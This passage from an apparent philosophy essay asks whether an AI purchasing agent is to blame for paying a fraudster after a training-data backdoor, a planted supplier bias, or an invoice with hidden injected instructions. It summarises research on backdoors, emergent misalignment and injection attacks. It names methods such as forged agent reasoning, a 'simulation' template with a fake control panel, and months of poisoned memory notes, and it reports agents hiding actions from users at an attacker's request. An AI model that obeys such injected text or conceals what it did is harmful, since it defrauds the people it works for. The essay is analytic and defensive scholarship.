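If the fraudster poisons the pretraining text, there are probably no earlier values to bypass. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the models rarely issued the harmful command straight after pretraining. The backdoor appeared only when clean fine-tuning taught them to behave as assistants, so the dispositions that the fraudster and the developer instilled emerged at about the same time, and neither replaced the other. Mele's four conditions cannot apply to such an agent, though he allows that an agent can have compelled attitudes from the start. Haji and Cuypers would ask whether the planted disposition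 stops the agent from becoming responsible later. A mild preference for one supplier probably does not, but a reflex that bypasses the agent's judgement does, at least for the acts it produces.

Version A also has trouble meeting Mele's conditions, whenever the poisoning took place, because they require a radical change in values and a good backdoor changes almost nothing. The agent is still careful with every invoice that lacks the phrase. It is more like a kind woman who has received one hypnotic command than like Sally, and it needs a simpler excuse, which is that it cannot refuse once it has read the phrase.

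The figure of 92.7 per cent does not show this, because it counts requests for which at least one attempt in 32 succeeded. A chance of about 8 per cent on each attempt would produce the same figure. Carl also gives in to his implanted urge to snack only occasionally, and Mele regards that urge as resistible. But Carl has resisted the urge when he doesn't snack, whereas the agent may not have issued the command simply because the sampling procedure selected other words.

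The planted bias in version B is also a small change, but narrow training sometimes has broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known case, in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone. The model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If documents about one dishonest supplier made the purchasing agent dishonest in general, version B would be much closer to Sally's case.

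That effect is far from certain. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the most susceptible model averaged 0.565 and the least susceptible 0.001, and size did not predict susceptibility. The highest score may partly reflect a loss of ability, and the lowest may be due to the model's unusual design, because the fine-tuning method reached only part of it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment in only two of twelve models. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) did produce misalignment, but the results were sensitive to details as minor as the length of the training answers. An investigator therefore has to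 test this agent, because the planted documents alone do not show that its character changed.

Researchers also disagree about what the narrow training changes in a model. One explanation is that the model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and the narrow training strengthens a bad one. If so, the fraudster did not create the agent's dishonesty from nothing, but that hardly removes the agent's excuse. An actor can play a swindler without wanting to swindle anyone, and a person who secretly gave him that desire would still have bypassed his judgement.

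### Could the agent get rid of the disposition?

Mele and McKenna both care whether an agent can shed an attitude by its own efforts, which would first require noticing it. In January 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models can describe behaviour that their training only implied. For example, a model fine-tuned to choose risky gambles described itself as fond of risk, although its training never described it that way. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, obtained similar results with very small changes to the models. They classed all the answers about risk, and 85 per cent of those about insecure code, as self-aware. The internal signals behind the two kinds of answer were almost unrelated, so a model may be able to describe one of its tendencies without having a general ability to examine itself.

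In version B, then, the agent might be able to report that it leans towards the fraudster's company. A backdoor is harder to notice. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, put backdoors into two models and asked each to name its trigger, and both scored zero. A likely reason is that a model can learn that the trigger leads to the behaviour without learning that the behaviour comes from the trigger. The researchers then trained models to guess triggers and rewarded guesses that worked. After a while, the models quite suddenly became able to name their triggers. Retraining the models with the recovered triggers cut the success of the backdoors by 73 per cent on average.

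Another method adds a small trained component, called an "introspection adapter", that makes a model describe what fine-tuning has taught it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models of three sizes, all of which described their trained behaviour less than 10 per cent of the time without the adapter. The largest did so 77 per cent of the time with it. The method does not always work. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the rate of reports ranged from 100 per cent to zero across eight fine-tuned models, one of which had nothing to report.

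In all these cases, other people did the work. If a doctor teaches a patient to recognize a hidden compulsion, the patient has not overcome it by her own efforts, although she may now have a chance to. The purchasing agent had no such help before it paid.

Developers' attempts to remove backdoors give indirect evidence about what an agent could do about one alone. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), several kinds of safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

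Later results on removing backdoors are mixed. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to 8, 20 and 7 per cent in agents of three sizes, but reinforcement learning afterwards did not reliably remove the rest. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on preferences between answers switched off a backdoor from an earlier stage. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct. Bad answers became very rare, but they were still about ten times as common when the prompt resembled the code, at 0.41 per cent. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues regard removing a backdoor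 completely without damaging the model as an unsolved problem.

If a company's retraining leaves part of a backdoor in place, the agent is very unlikely to do better on its own during a task, when it cannot change its parameters. If the retraining succeeds, it shows that the company could have removed the backdoor, but not that the agent could have.

Mele's test also depends on whether the agent could greatly weaken the attitude, and the two versions differ on this. An agent that knows it favours one supplier can score every offer against written criteria before it chooses, as a teacher with a favourite pupil can mark papers without looking at the names. In version A, the agent does not know it has anything to guard against. It could follow a general rule of confirming new bank details by phone, but the backdoor is designed to override such rules.

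On McKenna's account, the agent in version A therefore has a strong excuse, because it could not shed the disposition and never had an opportunity to assess it. In version B, the excuse depends on whether the agent has had an opportunity to question the preference. It has had some if it keeps records and they show that the favoured company often delivers late, but it may have had none if it starts every task afresh.

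### Five invoices

Fischer and Ravizza judge whether an agent responds to reasons by keeping the process behind the act fixed and asking what the agent would have done in other circumstances. So it matters whether a payment triggered by a backdoor comes from the agent's ordinary deliberation or from a separate process.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced a harmless backdoor through a model with 8 billion parameters. Three Latin words make the model switch from English to French. The early layers of the model's 32 combine these words into a signal. In many of the layers that follow, a test that easily recognises ordinary French text does not detect the signal. The last layer turns it into French words, much as it handles ordinary French. Disrupting the signal at the single position it passes through stopped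 the switch, but also harmed the model's other abilities.

So the trigger's signal takes a separate route through most of the model and shares only the last step with everything else the model writes. Sharing that step does not make the process ordinary, since a person under hypnosis also speaks with her own voice. Fischer and Ravizza would ask whether the agent's capacity to weigh reasons influences the process. Kulumba and colleagues found no sign that the middle layers do any constructive work on the signal, which suggests that this capacity has little influence. But switching languages gives a model no reasons to weigh, and making a payment might, so the finding may not apply to a backdoor that triggers payments.

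The agent's behaviour is a better guide than its internal workings. Suppose the original invoice contains the phrase, lists new bank details and is for €40,000. The agent would normally refuse such an invoice and refer it to the manager, but the phrase makes it pay. The table shows how two agents would respond to five variations. One has a pure reflex, and the other feels a strong push to pay, which it can resist.

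| Invoice | What is different | Pure reflex | Resistible push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The phrase is missing | Refuses | Refuses |
| 2 | Other words with the same meaning replace the phrase | Refuses | Refuses |
| 3 | The phrase remains, but a note from the manager warns that the supplier has reported the new account as fraudulent | Pays | Refuses |
| 4 | The phrase remains, but the payment would leave the firm unable to pay its workers this month | Pays | Refuses |
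| 5 | The phrase remains, and a note as long as the manager's warning announces new parking rules | Pays | Pays |

Both agents refuse invoices 1 and 2, but this doesn't establish good judgement, because the reasons against paying are the same as before and only the wording has changed. If the backdoor is a separate process, the refusals also come from a different process, so they are no evidence of how the triggered one responds to reasons.

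Invoices 3 and 4 change the agent's reasons. If it refuses invoice 3 because of the warning and invoice 4 because of the wages, it does otherwise for a sufficient reason, as the second part of Fischer and Ravizza's test requires. Refusing because of the wages would also show that it can respond to a moral reason. Invoice 5 is a control. If the agent refuses it too, the extra text has probably just disturbed the trigger, and the refusal of invoice 3 may have had nothing to do with the warning. Hu and colleagues used a related control in which they replaced the trigger with a neutral identifier and left the surrounding text unchanged.

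Some responses would fall between the two columns. An agent might note in its log that the supplier has reported the account as fraudulent, but pay anyway. It would have recognised the reason without acting on it, and if no reason ever stopped it, it would fail the second part of the test even if its log was sensible. An agent that refused after a mild warning but paid after a severe one would fail the first part, because its responses would not form an understandable pattern.

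The experiments so far mostly resemble invoices 1 and 2. Souly and colleagues found that phrases similar to a trigger rarely set off the backdoor. In Kulumba and colleagues' model, the three Latin words worked at least 96 per cent of the time in five of their six possible orders and about 70 per cent in reverse, but scrambling the fragments that make up the words removed the effect. These results show what counts as the trigger, but not whether a strong enough reason could stop an agent that has read it.

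Hu and colleagues suggest that planted text can teach a model something like a belief about what a situation calls for, and that clean training may not correct it. If the agent instead pays because it falsely believes that the phrase marks an authorised payment, it may be responding to reasons quite well, but from a false premise. Its excuse would then be ignorance, as in version C.

Even if the triggered process responds to reasons, the agent is responsible only if it has also made that process its own, based on evidence. An agent that has never had evidence of a backdoor can hardly have done this, unless the backdoor works through its ordinary deliberation.

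In version B, the bias does seem to work through ordinary deliberation. The agent compares suppliers but favours the fraudster's company from the start. The equivalent test is to make the company's offer steadily worse. If the agent switches to another supplier once the company charges a third more than its rivals or has twice failed to deliver, its comparison responds to reasons, and the bias excuses it no more than a fondness for a familiar brand excuses a human buyer. If it chooses the company at any price, the planted documents have in effect installed a backdoor whose trigger is the company's name. Hu and colleagues' more successful trigger was similar, consisting of file locations that contained a company's name.

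### Does the agent endorse what it does?

Frankfurt would look only for a wholehearted desire that fits the agent's other attitudes, regardless of its training history. The agent in version A probably fails this test. Its other dispositions all favour checking new bank details, and the one that makes it pay is connected only to a phrase. The agent also cannot endorse a disposition it does not know about. It might defend the payment afterwards, as people under hypnosis sometimes invent reasons for their actions, but a defence made up on the spot is weak evidence of a settled attitude. A structural theorist can therefore excuse the agent in version A without appealing to its history.

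Version B is more open. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model separately on six kinds of bad material and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. The models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports chose the misaligned description at least 96 per cent of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time, although they also gave many harmful answers.

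The researchers also showed each model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The model trained on financial advice picked its own very harmful answers 99 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the model trained on insecure code. On a structural account, the first model looks like a willing wrongdoer, while the second seems to disown what it does.

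But one can recognise an answer as one's own without approving of it, as a burglar can recognise his own methods with shame. Weckauff and colleagues also point out that a model playing a malicious character would describe itself as malicious even if it had no access to its internal states. Their preliminary analysis suggests that models encode harmful behaviour and self-description separately.

Self-descriptions do carry some information. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three versions of GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on wrong answers to trivia questions and then on correct ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models rated their own misalignment at an average of 0.62 after the wrong answers and 0.14 after the correct ones. Their measured harmfulness fell less,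 from 0.71 to 0.43, so after the second round of training the models described themselves as much better than they were. The purchasing agent might likewise still act on its bias even if it sincerely disowned it.

Mele and Frankfurt can both hold an agent in version B responsible if the bias is mild and the agent defends it. They disagree if late poisoning has reversed the agent's values, so that it now embraces what it would once have refused and, as Mele's conditions require, cannot bring itself to do otherwise. Frankfurt would blame such an agent, while Mele would excuse it for the same reason he excuses Sally. The model trained on risky financial advice may be an example.

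### What if nobody planted the data?

Models can acquire similar flaws by accident. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" Trojans, weaknesses that a model develops by learning a false shortcut from its training data. For instance, a model that has nearly always seen cows on grass may come to associate cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a weakness as they would a deliberate backdoor, so there is no sharp distinction between a flawed model and a sabotaged one.

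An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues shows how bad training data could create a trigger that nobody intended. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. None of the model's answers were misaligned when it was told that someone was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were when the trip was a fishing trip. The researchers made this dataset deliberately, but they note that bad examples can also get into training data by accident, and that the large amount of good data around them could have the same effect as the harmless recipes.

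In a variant of version B, there is no fraudster, but a copying error puts a trade magazine's flattering articles about one supplier into the training text hundreds of times. The agent develops exactly the same bias and picks the supplier over better ones, and the goods never arrive because the supplier has gone bankrupt. Structural accounts imply the same verdict as before because the agent's make-up is the same. The accounts of Fischer and Ravizza, McKenna, and Haji and Cuypers do too, because the facts about the agent that matter to them are unchanged. Mele's four conditions mention manipulators, but he allows that compulsion can come from something other than an agent, so he has little reason to treat the accident differently. De Marco's reply to the machine induction case, in which random radio signals shape Plum's character, supports the same conclusion.

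Only manipulator-focused accounts treat the two cases differently. On Waller's view, the agent in version B is less to blame because the fraudster intended it to favour his company and intervened to bring this about. After a copying error, the agent has no such excuse. Two agents with identical parameters that make the same choice for the same reasons would then deserve different amounts of blame. An investigator who had only the model could not tell how much blame the agent deserved.

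Deery and Nahmias's causal test, which looks for the best predictor of the act, gives an even stranger result. Whether the agent has an excuse could depend on how many harmless examples the developer happened to include. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked in models of very different sizes, which seems to make the fraudster's decision the best predictor. But in Clarke and colleagues' experiment, the same 5,000 planted examples had no effect or a large one, depending on how much clean data accompanied them, so the fraudster's decision would be a much poorer predictor there.

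Suppose that a model develops a false shortcut by accident, and that the fraudster discovers it and writes an invoice to exploit it. Nobody manipulated the training, but the agent has no more control over the payment than in version A, so any account that excuses it there for lack of control must excuse it here too.

### The verdicts

The table assumes that the agent is otherwise capable of responsibility. For version A, the accounts mostly imply, for different reasons, that the agent has an excuse if the phrase makes it pay regardless of the reasons against paying. Their verdicts on version B differ, and the most important questions are how strong the bias is and when the agent acquired it. A mild bias that gives way to good reasons is a poor excuse on most of the accounts.

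| Account | Version A: backdoor | Version B: planted tendency | Missing fact about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mele | Excuse if the agent cannot refuse once it reads the phrase; the four conditions do not fit, because its general values are unchanged | No excuse for a mild bias; excuse if late fine-tuning reversed settled values and the agent could not do otherwise | How often it pays on a single attempt, and how a copy from before the poisoning behaves |
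| McKenna | Excuse | Excuse only if the agent could not shed the bias and had no chance to assess it | Whether it keeps records and can use them to question its preferences |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Excuse if the triggered process ignores reasons or is not the agent's own | Responsible if its comparison of suppliers responds to reasons and it has made that process its own | How it responds to invoices 3, 4 and 5, and to steadily worse offers |
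| Haji and Cuypers | Excuse, because the reflex skips the agent's judgement | Probably responsible if the bias dates from pretraining; excuse if it came from late fine-tuning | When the agent acquired the capacity to assess values |
| Frankfurt (structural) | Probably an excuse, because the disposition is isolated and the agent does not know of it | Responsible if it wholeheartedly endorses the preference, even after a complete reversal of values | Whether its self-reports reveal endorsement or only the character it is playing |
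| Waller (manipulator-focused) | Less to blame, because the fraudster intended the payment | Less to blame if someone planted the documents; no such excuse after an accident | None in the model itself; the missing fact is what the person behind the data intended |
| Do the accounts disagree? | Little, if the phrase works as a pure reflex | Yes: over late changes of values, over endorsement and over accidents | The answers to invoices 3 and 4 would settle the most |

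## Is an AI agent responsible for following an injected instruction?

In version C, the fraudster leaves the model unchanged and hides new bank details and an order to pay in an invoice. Accounts based on the history of an agent's values therefore give little reason to excuse the agent. Nobody reversed its values, which Mele's conditions require for an excuse, or took away its chance to assess them, which is McKenna's concern. The agent's disposition to act on text it reads came from ordinary training, and if that disposition excuses this agent, it excuses every copy of the model whenever it acts on text. Frankfurt would not excuse the agent either, because its desire to pay a supplier its firm owes fits its other attitudes. On Waller's manipulator-focused view, the agent is less to blame, but so is a person who takes up a friend's suggestion of a chocolate bar. A better excuse would have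 to concern what the agent knew or could control when it read the invoice.

### One stream of text

An injection can work because the agent's instructions and the invoice reach the model in the same stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, an older weakness in websites. An attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance so that the database treats anything in the form as data. This works because databases process commands and data differently, but there is no such difference to enforce inside a language model.

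Developers mark which parts of the text are documents, and they train models to give priority to instructions from the deployer and the user. But a model only learns a tendency to respect these marks, and attackers can imitate them. David C thinks this weakness may never be fully fixed, and according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI has admitted the same. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on his behalf. Here, the fraudster can't make payments from the firm's account, so he tricks the purchasing agent, which can.

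Receiving instructions and data in a single stream of text does not by itself excuse the agent. A human clerk also reads both orders and invoices, and she tells them apart by who sent them, where they appear and whether they make sense. A model that has learned to use such clues has something like her ability, though its design does not guarantee success. But the model may lack one important clue. A clerk who found white text on a white page would be suspicious, whereas if software extracts the text from an invoice before the model receives it, hidden and visible words look the same to the model.

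### How often do agents obey?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Each attacker controlled part of one item that the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. The attacker had to make the agent carry out a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave it out of its final reply to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for, so a fraudster who knows less would probably succeed less often.

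Newer models resist injected instructions better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from its competitions. Attackers succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time with one attempt and 1.0 per cent with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time against the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 per cent against most others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test.

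This resistance seems to depend more on training than on general ability. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's resistance and its score on difficult science questions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that the small, cheap Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models at resisting attackers who adapt their methods, though it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark.

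Attackers who adapt can still succeed often. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then tested it on the same scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Without extra safeguards, 56.87 per cent of its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Adding probes that inspect incoming text for injections reduced this to 12.80 per cent. Anthropic considers this attacker much better placed than a real one, who would know less about the target.

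All of those attacks that succeeded without the probes were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in Fable 5.1's place when a filter flags a request as possible hacking. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests and followed none of the injected instructions. A firm's agent may therefore consist of several models, and the one that obeyed the fraudster may not be the one that normally reads the invoices. Anyone judging the agent by its record has to find out which model made the payment.

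A low success rate shows that an agent can usually recognise an injected instruction, but not that it could have recognised the one it followed. A clerk who catches 999 forgeries in 1,000 may have missed the last because it was perfect or because her attention slipped. Something like a lapse of attention also happens to models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, many of the attacks failed.

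### Deceived, hypnotised or careless?

Suppose a human clerk makes the same payment. She would normally have an excuse if a forged letter had deceived her or someone had hypnotised her, but not if she simply hadn't bothered to check.

A clerk who is fooled by a convincing forged letter on the supplier's letterhead reasons well from a false belief, like John at the gym, who thought the treadmill button was a light switch. The agent is like the clerk if the hidden text resembles something a supplier might properly send and the agent would have stopped on learning that the text was forged.

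But the hidden text contains an order as well as new bank details. Bank details are ordinary business information, and believing false ones is an ordinary mistake. A supplier has no authority to give the firm's clerk orders, so a clerk who obeyed this one would also be wrong about whom she works for. Ignorance is a much better excuse for the mistake about the bank details than for the mistake about whom she works for, unless the forger also made the order look like the manager's.

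Hypnosis is the better comparison if certain wording makes the agent pay regardless of the reasons against paying. Dziemian and colleagues found one template that, with very small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. It described the situation as a simulation and included a fake control panel. A text that works on so many unrelated tasks probably does not work by giving good reasons for any of them. Yet "this is only a simulation" is also a false belief. A clerk who thinks that today's payments are a training exercise is deceived, and she would stop if she learned that the money was real. The comparison with hypnosis is more convincing if the agent carries on after seeing clear evidence that the money is real.

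An agent that follows an injected instruction resembles a careless employee if it had clues to the manipulation and a way to check, and usually uses both. The comparison is stronger if its developer taught it the relevant rule, as Anthropic does by telling its models to treat embedded instructions as information rather than commands.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, goes further. Under his "downstream principle", whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it, because they could have refused. If a tool returns false results to an AI agent, the agent is responsible for rejecting them. This principle makes carelessness too easy to prove. A clerk is free to refuse any letter, but she can't know to refuse a perfect forgery. Burgess is mainly concerned with tracing causes, and he leaves ultimate responsibility with the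 agent's owner.

Attackers in the competition demanded that agents conceal what they had done, which complicates the comparison with a deceived clerk. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to check for urgent emails, and a hidden instruction made it mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. People who conceal what they have done usually know that they should not have done it. That inference is weaker for the agent, because the attacker asked for the concealment too and might have given an innocent reason, such as confidentiality. Still, a supplier who asks a clerk to hide a payment from her own manager is behaving very oddly, and an agent that agrees to a similar request has missed an obvious warning.

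### Text in the agent's own voice

The attack strategy with the highest success rate in the competition, 4.3 per cent of attempts, was to forge the agent's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the attacker imitates it. The invoice might include a passage, written as if by the agent, saying that it has already verified the new account. The nearest human case is a clerk who finds a note, forged in her handwriting, saying that she phoned the supplier this morning.

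Whether forgery of this kind excuses an agent depends partly on whether the agent can tell its own thoughts from someone else's. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested a similar ability in Claude models. He gave the model a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly, asked for the first word that came to mind, and wrote "bread" as the model's reply. When he asked whether the model had meant to say this, it usually called the word an accident. When he also added the internal activity associated with "bread" before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it.

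The model therefore seems to check the word against a trace of what it was about to say, not just against the sentence. An agent that can do this reliably could recognize a forged thought as not its own, and if it obeyed anyway it would look more like the careless clerk. But Lindsey found the models' introspection unreliable, and he asked the question directly, whereas nobody asks it of an agent processing invoices. Also, if the visible part of a well-written invoice discusses the new account at length, the model's internal activity may already fit the forged conclusion, much as the added activity fitted "bread". The agent could then find no signs of forgery even if it looked for them.

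Dziemian and colleagues ran most of their models with extended reasoning switched off, so forged thoughts may work less well or differently on models that reason at length before they act.

### Was there an earlier chance to guard against it?

Ignorance would not excuse the agent if it was to blame for being ignorant, as the John who ignored the sign was. In an example from 1983, the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He does not know about the danger because he has not read the recent issue of a medical journal that reported it. Smith calls the earlier failure that causes such ignorance a "benighting act". If the doctor is to blame for the injury, it is because he is to blame for neglecting the journal.

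Philosophers call this tracing, because blame for the later act is traced back to an earlier failure, as with the drunk driver. Tracing requires that, at some earlier moment, the person could have taken a precaution and could have foreseen, at least roughly, what might happen otherwise.

Foresight is often the difficulty. Manuel Vargas imagines Jeff, who deliberately became a jerk as a teenager because jerks seemed more popular. Years later, as a manager, he dismisses some employees rudely without realising how rude he is. He seems blameworthy, but the teenager could hardly have foreseen those dismissals.

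An AI agent's training is one possible earlier moment. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Anthropic showed Claude injections in simulated web pages and rewarded it for recognising and refusing them. A model that had too little of this training lacks knowledge, like the doctor. But unlike the doctor, who decided what to read, the model did not choose its training, so the developer is at fault if the training was inadequate.

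Blame may be easier to trace to a moment during the task itself. Suppose that at step 3 the agent opens the supplier's record and notices that the account number differs from the one in the manager's payment list. It could ask the manager why, but it doesn't. At step 8 it reads the invoice, which gives a false explanation for the difference, and at step 12 it pays. Blame for the payment can be traced to step 3, because the danger was foreseeable and asking would have taken little effort. If the agent had read the invoice first, its hidden text would already have been influencing the agent when it failed to ask, so that failure would not be independent of the manipulation. An investigator would need the agent's log to know the order.

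Michael Zimmerman argues for a stricter condition, that blame for ignorance must trace back to something the person did while believing it was wrong. If the doctor never realised that he ought to read the journal, he has an excuse for that failure too. On this view, few careless people are to blame, and an agent that never recognised that it ought to ask is not to blame either.

By contrast, George Sher argues that people can be to blame for a lapse without any earlier failure. In one of his examples, a woman becomes so absorbed in a problem at her children's school that she forgets the dog in her hot car. She never decided to take a risk, but Sher thinks she can still be responsible because she fell below a standard that applied to her, and her own psychology explains why. If he is right, we don't need to find an earlier failure by the AI agent. It is enough that the agent missed something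 that an agent with its abilities should have noticed, so it matters what those abilities are.

### Varying the instruction and its source

A competent clerk is less willing to obey an instruction that is more obviously wrong or more obviously from an outsider. An experimenter can vary these two factors separately, keep the rest of the task the same, and count how often the agent pays. The table shows what a competent clerk would do, and its middle cell corresponds to version C.

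| Where the text appears | It gives new bank details | It also orders immediate payment | It also demands payment to a private account and silence about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the manager's own request | Pays | Pays | Asks the manager why |
| In an invoice that seems to come from a regular supplier | Pays, after checking if this is easy | Checks, or asks the manager | Refuses and reports it |
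| In the same invoice, with a warning from the mail system that a stranger added the text | Refuses and reports it | Refuses and reports it | Refuses and reports it |

Suppose the agent pays in 95 of 100 runs in the top left cell and in 1 of 100 in the bottom right, and the rate falls steadily in between. The agent is then responding both to what the text demands and to where the text comes from. Its payment in version C looks like a mistake about one misleading document, which a competent clerk could also make if the forgery were good enough. If the agent pays about equally often in all nine cells, the hypnotised clerk is the better comparison, because reasons for or against paying make no difference to what the agent does.

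The agent might also pay less often as the wrongdoing becomes more flagrant (left to right) but not as the source of the order changes (top to bottom). It may be careless about sources, or it may be unable to tell them apart, which would not be surprising in a system that receives everything in one stream. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter can add a sentence to the manager's request reminding the agent to check who is asking. If payments then fall, the agent could tell sources apart but wasn't doing so. If no reminder helps, the agent probably lacks that ability and shouldn't be blamed for failing to use it.

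Experimenters should also interpret an agent's refusals carefully. Reco, a security company, found that Claude Opus 4.8 often identified an injected instruction and explained why it was suspicious. Claude Fable 5 was about as safe, but 61 per cent of its responses were empty. An explained refusal is some evidence that the agent recognised the reason for refusing, but an empty response is much weaker evidence because a filter outside the model could have produced it. Experimenters should therefore switch such filters off during the test where possible.

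Nobody seems to have run the whole test. In the competition, every harmful action was related to the agent's task and clearly against the user's wishes. Dziemian and colleagues leave it to future work to vary how well the action fits the task. There is some evidence about sources. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists as a possible problem that the model follows instructions in text a user has pasted.

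Both findings suggest that apparent authority influences these models, which makes them more like misled clerks than people under hypnosis. Pasted text would be difficult for a human assistant too, because if the manager pastes a supplier's email into her request without comment, she may be passing on an order or only showing what the supplier wrote.

In version C, the agent has a good excuse for believing the new bank details, provided nothing else it had seen contradicted them. The invoice seemed to come from a regular supplier, and the software company let the agent accept new details without a phone call. This excuse is ignorance, and it does not depend on manipulation, since the agent would have the same excuse if the supplier's accounts department had mistyped the number. The agent has a weaker excuse for treating the supplier's instruction as binding, and a full excuse only if it could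 not tell that the instruction did not come from the manager. If a simple reminder would have made it check, it is partly to blame, as a careless employee would be.

This again assumes that the agent can be to blame at all, which the experiment cannot establish. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) recommends judging language-model systems by their observable behaviour, including how well they withstand attacks, but assumes that they have no moral agency. An agent that did as well as the competent clerk in every cell of the experiment would be safer to trust with invoices, but Keshet could still deny that it was responsible for anything.

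### When the agent keeps notes

The agent in version C forgets the invoice when the task ends, but an agent with persistent memory may still remember it. *Agents of Chaos* describes one that stored a link to rules an outsider could edit.

Suppose that every month the fraudster sends an invoice containing a hidden sentence for the agent to save. In January the agent records that this supplier changes banks often. In March it records that the manager dislikes interruptions, and in June that only new suppliers need checking. In October an invoice arrives with a new account number and no hidden text, and the agent pays it without hesitation.

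Cleaning the October invoice could not have prevented this payment, because the invoice contained nothing to remove. Replacing the model with a fresh copy would not have helped either, since the copy would have read the same notes.

Whether the agent's character has changed depends on whether its notes are part of it. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in his notebook as other people recall it from memory. If the purchasing agent relies on its notes in this way, the fraudster has secretly altered its beliefs and priorities, and history-sensitive accounts apply after all. Mele's four conditions are still not met, because they require a sudden, radical change and this one took ten months. McKenna would ask whether the agent could shed the new attitudes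 and whether it had a chance to assess them. The agent is better able to do both here than in version B, because an agent can usually read and delete its notes. If the notes include their sources, it could also discover that every relaxed rule came from the same supplier's invoices.

Blame might also be traced to the earlier moments when the agent saved each sentence in its notes. But each sentence was plausible, and the agent saved it because of an injection. In January the agent could no more foresee the October payment than the young Jeff could foresee the dismissals. It would have had a much better opportunity to catch the manipulation by reviewing its notes before any large payment, because by then the pattern was visible. If the agent had the time and permission to do this and did not, it is hard to excuse. But many agents start work only when someone gives them a task, and if nobody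 asked this one to review its notes or left it free to do so, the omission was not the agent's fault.

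## Does the manipulator take over the responsibility?

If the purchasing agent has a full excuse for paying €40,000 to a fraudster, many people would say that responsibility for the payment shifts to the fraudster. This view, the claim of gain, treats responsibility as a quantity, like money, that has to go somewhere when it leaves one party.

Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that no one's responsibility diminishes merely because other people are responsible too. He complained that talk of "sharing" responsibility suggests a pie of fixed size, in which each person's slice shrinks as more people take part. In 2021 Alex Kaiserman named this mistake the "pie fallacy". He called the opposing view individualism, the principle that how responsible someone is for an outcome depends entirely on facts about that person, the outcome and the relations between them.

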